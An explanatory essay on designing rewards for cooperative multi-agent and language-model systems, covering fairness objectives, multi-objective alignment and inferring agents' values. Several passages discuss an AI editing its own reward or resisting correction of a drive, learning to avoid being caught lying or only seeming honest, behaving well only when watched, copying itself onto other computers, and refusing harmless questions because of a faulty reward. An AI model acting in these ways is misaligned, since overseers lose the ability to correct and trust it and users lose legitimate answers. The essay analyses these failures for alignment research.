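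An agent in this game can't benefit from one-sided sharing either. Suppose the first agent always cooperates and gives the second a share g of its reward. The second gets 5 by defecting and 3 + 3g by cooperating, so it cooperates only if g is above two-thirds. The first agent then keeps less than the 1 point it would get if both defected.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) proposes a method called LASE, in which each agent gives part of its reward to the others and adjusts each gift according to its relationship with the recipient, which it learns from experience. When the same agents meet repeatedly, an agent can stop giving to a partner that always defects, so it loses only what it gave before it found out. The paper supports the method with a theoretical analysis of repeated games and experiments in larger games that unfold over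 space and time. A partner that cooperates just often enough to keep receiving gifts would be a harder test than one that always defects.

Willis and colleagues prefer a contract, since self-interested agents may have no reason to start caring about others, but they can all gain from an exchange. This is convincing for two agents, because neither benefits from the other's generosity unless both sign. In a larger group, an agent may do better by not signing. Suppose three people play the game with the fund that doubles contributions. If all three sign and contribute, each ends up with 2 dollars. If only two sign and agree to keep less than two-thirds of their rewards, they still contribute, and each gets 1.33 dollars. The third person also gets 1.33 from the fund but keeps their own dollar, ending up with 2.33. That is more than they would get by signing, so the decision to sign is itself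 a social dilemma.

### Fairness terms

A group can maximise its total and still leave somebody with nothing. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues tried to prevent this by adapting *inequity aversion*, an idea from behavioural economics, for learning agents. As Mohamed and colleagues restate it, each agent receives

own reward − α × (average amount others are ahead) − β × (average amount the agent is ahead)

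Each average includes all the other agents, counting as zero any that are not ahead (in the average for agents ahead) or not behind (in the average for agents behind). To determine who is ahead, the method compares running totals of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an inequity-averse agent gets 5 − 5β by defecting against a cooperator, so it cooperates if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, it gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects. A selfish partner therefore cannot exploit it, but two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection. An exchange with s below 0.6 would prevent this.

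Mohamed and colleagues tested several social terms in Clean Up with five agents and eight runs per method. The most productive groups were purely benevolent, meaning each agent gained when the others' average rose. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The benevolent term affected only the agents' training, so it did not compensate those that cleaned.

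Inequity-averse agents split the cleaning and the apples much more evenly when Mohamed and colleagues changed how the agents judged one another. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards and used those predictions to estimate the others' rewards, including what they would earn later. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the total was only about 12 per cent lower.

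The estimate of later earnings mattered because an agent that has just eaten an apple looks richer than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for both. Without it, agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether. But when each agent could see only part of the map, the estimates were misleading and cooperation collapsed. In Commons Harvest, where agents can also fine each other by firing a beam, inequity-averse agents without the estimate either almost stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and the group's total fell to −1,935.

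A different way to make fairness count is to use logarithms, which make an extra point worth more to somebody who has little. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise

log(own return) + α × (sum of the logs of the others' returns)

Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In a two-player game where T is above R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches

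(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

The formula needs positive payoffs, so it can't handle the 0 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of about 0.29, compared with two-thirds for an ordinary weighted sum. Adding 10 raises the threshold to about 0.55, although the game is the same, so the designer has to choose a zero point, as with SFELLA. The formula also guarantees less than the self-interest level does, because with 1 added, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until α reaches about 0.63.

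Xu and colleagues compared this objective with the plain group total in Clean Up, using seven agents. With the fair objective at α = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode, divided roughly evenly. With the plain total, it collected about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) later described such unequal roles as "leader-follower" dynamics in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*.

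Agents trained on the plain total earned a lower total here, so the problem was in the learning. Xu and colleagues say this happened because the team reward hides the effects of each agent's actions. Consistent with this, they also found that α = 0.7 worked better than α = 1. But the apples grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, and training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 5 million in Mohamed and colleagues' study. The most successful version of the algorithm also departs from the theory, and Xu and colleagues have no proof that it settles on an equilibrium.

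Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared online in July 2026, use one setting for altruism and another for fairness. For two agents with positive returns, the formula is

(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α measures selfishness, and a lower ρ means more concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, so with α = 0.5, returns of 8 and 2 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. The unequal returns are worth 4.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 3.2 at ρ = −1, while the equal returns remain worth 5. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to future returns, so an agent still gets credit for cleaning done before the apples grow.

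Pairs of agents trained in a version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean failed. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, in two runs with inequity aversion, and in none with a team reward or selfish rewards. The pairs with both preferences collected 0.31 apples per step, compared with 0.18 under the team reward. In further tests, more altruistic pairs cleaned more. Pairs that cared more about fairness divided the work and the apples more evenly but did the same amount of cleaning. But the split became very unequal again when the agents cared almost entirely about each other.

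Wei and colleagues note that their agents rarely punish free riders, so a partner trained differently could exploit them. Their agents also learned slowly, because rewards that an agent did nothing to cause add noise.

In the harvesting game, where the agents had to leave enough apples for regrowth, concern for fairness made little difference. Two selfish agents shared almost equally (0.99, where 1 is perfect equality), but they stripped the orchard and collected 0.49 apples per step. Agents with both preferences collected 0.72, though in a single training run. In a test with five agents, varying ρ between 1 and −1 had no significant effect, and even ρ = −10 did not completely stop overharvesting.

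## What the trained agent ends up pursuing

Sharing rewards, raising a weight or opening a footbridge can make considerate behaviour earn the most reward, and training then makes that behaviour more common. But several goals can lead to the same behaviour, and so to the same reward, as with the courier on the footbridge.

### Goals that fit the same training

Suppose designers train four couriers only on days when the footbridge is open, and each courier happens to learn a different goal. The table shows the route each one takes during training and in two new situations.

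| Goal the courier has learned | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Bridge closed, new route worth (9, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | Bridge | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Neighbours' return | Bridge | Detour | Detour |
| Sum of the two returns | Bridge | Detour | New route |
| Crossing bridges | Bridge | Looks for another bridge | Looks for another bridge |

While the bridge stays open, the couriers make no mistakes for the learning algorithm to correct, so another year of the same training would not change them. If the designers close the bridge on some training days, they will identify the first and last couriers. They still can't tell the second from the third until a route opens that gives the courier 5 points and takes a tenth of a point from the neighbours.

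In *Reward Function Design* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes one way an agent's goal can come to differ from its reward. Many agents judge their plans with a learned estimate of future reward, because the reward arrives only after they act. Training keeps the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted. That correction comes soon enough if a courier tramples one flowerbed, but too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself onto other computers or edit its own reward function.

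### Several rewards for one language model

Language models also learn from several rewards at once. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Helpfulness and harmlessness can each have their own reward model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that two such reward models ranked pairs of responses in the same order only about 26 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The responses came from a language model that had trained on neither reward model.

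Each reward pushes the model's parameters along its own gradient. Suppose the model answers a question about hunting in three ways, each a third of the time. The average reward is 0.6 under both objectives, and the push on each response is its reward minus that average.

| Response | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Push from helpfulness | Push from harmlessness | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
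| Plain answer | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Answer with safety advice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The gradients conflict over the plain answer and the refusal, but a small step along their average still improves both objectives, because it makes the answer with safety advice more likely. If the model never gave that answer, the gradients would cancel exactly at equal weights and the model would learn nothing. Conflicting gradients can therefore mean that the objectives themselves conflict, or only that the model hasn't found a response that suits both.

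A conflict on one question can also affect responses to others, since the same parameters produce every response. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse a question about bombs may make it more likely to refuse one about fireworks.

### One model for every set of weights

People want different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. Lee and colleagues instead write the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training they vary these weights and use them to combine the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards for each response. Asked which animals to hunt for fun, one of their models listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

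The designer still has to choose which weights to train the model on. When Lee and colleagues drew mostly balanced weights, the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness but almost none between humour and helpfulness. Drawing mostly lopsided weights fixed the problem with humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution of weights during training. In each round, it tests some weights, shifts the distribution towards those where the model scores worst, and trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. It keeps a spread of weights rather than using only the worst set, because the worst set could change sharply from one round to the next.

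Their Proposition 1 gives a condition for one model to serve all preferences. Let V*(w) be the highest weighted return that any setting of the model's internal numbers could achieve at weights w. The condition is that a single setting achieves

J_w > V*(w) − ε for every w

Such a model is within ε of the best possible result for each set of weights. It is also within ε of the best worst-case result, whatever distributions of weights the adversary may choose from.

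With the bridge closed and weights that sum to 1, the courier meets the condition for any positive ε if it reads the weight on the neighbours each morning, then takes the shortcut when that weight is below 0.375 and the detour when it is above. A courier that always takes the detour falls 6 points short when the neighbours' weight is zero.

The converse is false. The first courier's lowest score is 6.25, at a weight of 0.375. If it took the lane when the neighbours' weight was zero, it would score 7 there instead of 10, but its lowest score would still be 6.25, so it would do equally well by the worst-case standard. An adversary that looks for low scores would also keep choosing 0.375, where even a perfect courier scores lowest, although the courier has nothing left to learn there.

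The proposition assumes that a suitable model exists but does not show that training will find it. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between their model and models trained separately for each set of weights. A large gap would show that ε is large, but a small gap can't prove that ε is small, because the separate models may not be optimal either. The condition covers only outcomes that are best for some weighted sum, so it would never require the courier to take the lane.

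In experiments with a small language model from 2023, MAESTRO took about 9 hours of processor time to train, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models, and matched or beat their results. Its worst result across the weights was also better than the worst result of each of four other methods, which all took more than twice as long to train. When the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted return was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method. On summaries, where the two objectives hardly conflicted, it had little or no advantage.

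A model trained on one pair of objectives could also follow weights for a different pair. Its range was four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts, so it had learned something more general than two fixed responses to two instructions. Because the weights are given in the prompt, whoever writes that line sets them, including a user who asks for no harmlessness at all.

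The models also learned the wrong behaviour from faults in their rewards. In one data set, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored those refusals highly, while a second harmlessness model that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training gave them low scores. Byrnes calls this outer misalignment, where the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. The courier with a goal of crossing bridges shows inner misalignment, where the reward is right but the agent has learned a different goal.

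### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Designers can also reward a language model directly for moral choices. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues, who trained a language-model agent in social-dilemma games. They wrote separate utilitarian rewards, which depend on everyone's payoffs, and deontological rewards, which depend on whether the agent keeps a rule. They also considered the games' own payoffs.

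The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of reward exchange shows how such rewards can differ. If the utilitarian reward is the two players' total payoff, the agent should always cooperate, because cooperating brings a total of 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting brings 5 and 2. If the deontological reward is the agent's own payoff minus a large penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, the agent should cooperate with a cooperative partner but may defect against a persistent defector. An observer who saw only games with cooperative partners could not tell the two agents apart.

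Tennant and colleagues found that the trained agent carried its moral framework over to similar games. *MoralReason* objects that these games were too close to the training games, and the training too long, to show that the agent had learned a general principle. A harder test would change the payoffs so that the principles recommend different actions. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 8 instead of 5, the players' combined payoff would be 8 if the agent defected and 6 if it cooperated. The utilitarian agent should then defect, while an agent that follows the rule should cooperate. An agent that had only learned to pick the option that meant cooperation in training would also cooperate, so detecting it would require another test with the options relabelled.

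Good behaviour towards other agents can also reduce an agent's own payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could leave models open to exploitation by selfish partners. The utilitarian agent above has this weakness, because its reward gives it no reason to stop cooperating with a partner that always defects.

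With supervised training, the designer doesn't have to write a reward for the model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. The researchers calculated the best choices for a purely self-interested player and for a "homo moralis", an economist's model of a player with both moral and selfish motives. They then trained two versions of GPT-4o, one to copy each set of choices. The designer can closely control the examples used in this kind of training, but copied choices are consistent with as many different goals as rewarded choices are.

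*MoralReason* proposes training a model's reasoning as well as its choices, which would give designers more to check. The extra check would help most if the reasoning the model writes down is what leads to its choices.

### Does concern for others come free?

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that a selfish reward might produce some concern for others by accident. An animal cannot experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to generalise from those it has met. Its mental representations of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are similar. A learned reward model that treats similar situations alike will therefore give some weight to her pain, even if the underlying reward covers only the animal's own.

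Millidge points out that people tend to empathise more with those who resemble them, as this account predicts, and that some rats refuse to press a lever that gives them food but shocks another rat. He suggests that an AI system trained on human text might represent people's experiences similarly enough to its own to empathise with them too.

Byrnes replies that further learning would remove this kind of concern. Suppose a robot loses 1 point whenever it gets knocked over. It predicts the loss by adding two learned numbers, one for "somebody is falling" and one for "it is me". After its first fall, it might set both to −0.5. When it sees a person fall, it predicts a loss of 0.5, but no loss follows, so it raises the first number to 0. The next time the robot itself falls, it loses more than it predicted, so it lowers both numbers again. As the two kinds of fall alternate, the first number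 settles at 0 and the second at −1, and the robot no longer predicts a loss when someone else falls.

The correction depends on experiences that separate the two cases. If the robot and a person always fell together, the robot's prediction would never be wrong and its concern could last. The footbridge has a similar effect on the courier, whose return rises with the neighbours' every day. But such concern would be fragile, because learning would start to remove it on the first day the bridge closed.

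Millidge accepts that strong training would probably remove the effect. He sees it as a starting signal that evolution shaped in animals and that designers could strengthen in AI systems. Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap and thinks evolved mechanisms may use the overlap. The rats' refusals fit both views, since they don't show whether the concern arose by default or needed a special mechanism to maintain it. For AI, the two disagree less than it first seems, because neither expects accidental concern to survive strong training without help.

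### Building in social drives

Byrnes proposes making the concern part of the reward instead. For the robot, the designer could train a separate detector for people in distress and subtract its output from the reward. Seeing a person fall would then lower the robot's reward, and there would be no prediction error to correct. He thinks the brain does something like this. On his account, its detector for other people learns only while they are physically present, so we don't learn that an absent friend's suffering is harmless to us.

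Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does, as most rewards in AI research do. He argues that such a reward can penalise lying only when the agent is caught, so a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught. A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts could in principle penalise lying itself, but the designer would need a reliable way to read those thoughts.

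*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* develops this into a proposal for a hypothetical future AI that learns the way Byrnes thinks the brain does. The AI would have two social drives. Sympathy Reward is positive when the agent thinks someone it cares about is happy, and negative when it thinks they are suffering. Approval Reward depends on what the agent thinks others feel about it. Byrnes would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

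A powerful agent that pursued only people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, and one that pursued only their approval might brainwash them into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that seeking approval would also lead the agent to take pride in qualities such as honesty and in respecting people's wishes, which would give it a reason not to drug them. But an agent that seeks a particular person's approval may find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He therefore leans towards an agent that also finds resolving its own confusion rewarding and might come to take pride in sharing what it understands. He calls this route convoluted and is unsure how it works even in people.

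The two drives could also conflict. An agent that wanted to maximise pleasure but respected social norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue with himself, where the optimist replies that an agent proud of respecting people could foresee the drift and object to it. Sympathy should work at some strength between having no effect and overriding everything else, but Byrnes doesn't know what that strength is.

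An agent may also have a reason to remove a drive that interferes with its existing goals. Byrnes gives the example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. They edit their own rewards to serve what they value now, giving up the pleasure they would otherwise get from drinking.

Suppose a courier has already learned to pursue only its own return when the designer adds a drive that makes trampling gardens unpleasant. The drive will lead it to take the detour instead of the shortcut, which lowers its own return by 6 points a trip. If the courier understands this and can edit its own reward, it does better by its present standards to delete the drive before its behaviour changes. A courier that already cared about the neighbours would not have this reason to delete the drive and might even protect it. This seems to favour building social drives in from the start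 of training. However, a courier with a badly designed drive might also resist its designer's attempts to correct that drive.

### Can an observer recover the mix?

A designer who is unsure what an agent pursues might try to infer it from evidence about choices. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study how much people's comparisons reveal about the objectives behind them. A person sees two runs and can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different way. Standard methods often discard the "incomparable" answers, although they show where the objectives conflict.

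In their model, each answer has a score, and higher scores make an answer more likely. Take the difference between the two runs on each of d objectives. Then

score for preferring the first run = ½ × sum of the differences

score for "incomparable" = γ × √d × standard deviation of the differences + β

The score for preferring the second run is the negative of the score for preferring the first, and "equally good" has a fixed score. The parameter γ measures how sensitive the person is to conflict, and β measures how readily they call things incomparable in general.

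With γ = 0.5 and β = 0, the differences between the courier's shortcut and detour are 6 and −10. "Incomparable" scores about 5.7, higher than the 2 for a preference for the detour. Between the shortcut and the footbridge, the differences are −1 and −11. A preference for the footbridge scores 6, higher than the roughly 3.5 for "incomparable".

Drago and colleagues prove that enough varied comparisons identify the total of the objectives if people answer as the model assumes and each objective is a weighted sum of known features. The separate objectives are harder to recover. With two, the designer can't tell from the answers which is which or how large the conflict between them is. The shortcut's returns of (10, 0) might be estimated as (7.5, 2.5) and the detour's (4, 10) as (5.5, 8.5), or both pairs might have their numbers swapped. The designer would learn that the detour is better in total,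 but not which number in each pair belongs to the neighbours.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of differences fit the same answers, because the answers depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. For example, (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) have the same sum and spread, but one objective gains at the expense of two in the first set, while two gain at the expense of one in the second. A policy that is best for the recovered total is still best for the true total. A designer who wants to favour one objective strongly has less assurance that the policy that looks best is the best one for the true objectives.

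*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* starts from what agents do, without asking anyone to compare runs. In a group of n agents, it assumes that agent i acts on

own intrinsic reward + λ_i/(n − 1) × sum of the others' intrinsic rewards

and tries to recover both the intrinsic rewards and each agent's altruism level λ. The model assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each has the same λ towards everyone. The main proofs also assume that the agents are in equilibrium and choose better actions more often by a known formula.

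Watching one group isn't enough to identify the agents' intrinsic rewards, even for an observer who knows every λ, because the rewards could still differ by potential-based shaping. Moving agents between groups helps. A courier that takes the detour around Ann's garden may care about Ann or just like the longer road. If it takes the shortcut when the only garden in the way belongs to Ben, who doesn't mind, a preference for the longer road looks much less likely.

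The paper proves that if each agent appears in two groups whose members affect the course of the game in sufficiently different ways, the observer can recover every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Under the same conditions, this holds even if the observer doesn't know the agents' altruism levels. In a two-player game, observing three agents in all three possible pairings can be enough.

The researchers tested their methods on randomly generated games and on a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game, with antisocial chefs. They report recovering both the intrinsic rewards and the altruism levels accurately. They also found that failing to separate the two can produce hostile agents. Suppose Ann's intrinsic reward is r_A, Ben's is r_B, and Ann gives Ben's reward a weight of −2. An observer who doesn't separate Ann's intrinsic reward from her altruism level will think her intrinsic reward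 is r_A − 2r_B. A helper that adds this to Ben's reward will pursue r_A − r_B and work against Ben.

These methods recover rewards that explain the behaviour in the groups observed. An agent that is kind to some people and hostile to others doesn't fit the model, and one that behaves well only under observation could make the recovered rewards misleading. Even if the courier is honest, always takes its best route and always finds the footbridge open, the observer can't rule out that it is slightly spiteful, because any λ above about −0.09 leads it across the bridge.

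A courier that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about what it values. Suppose it chooses each route with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the route's value. A selfish courier will take the shortcut on about 27 per cent of days, while one that counts the neighbours' return equally with its own will almost always take the bridge. As the selfish courier gets better at choosing its best route, it stops making the mistakes that distinguish it from the other courier.
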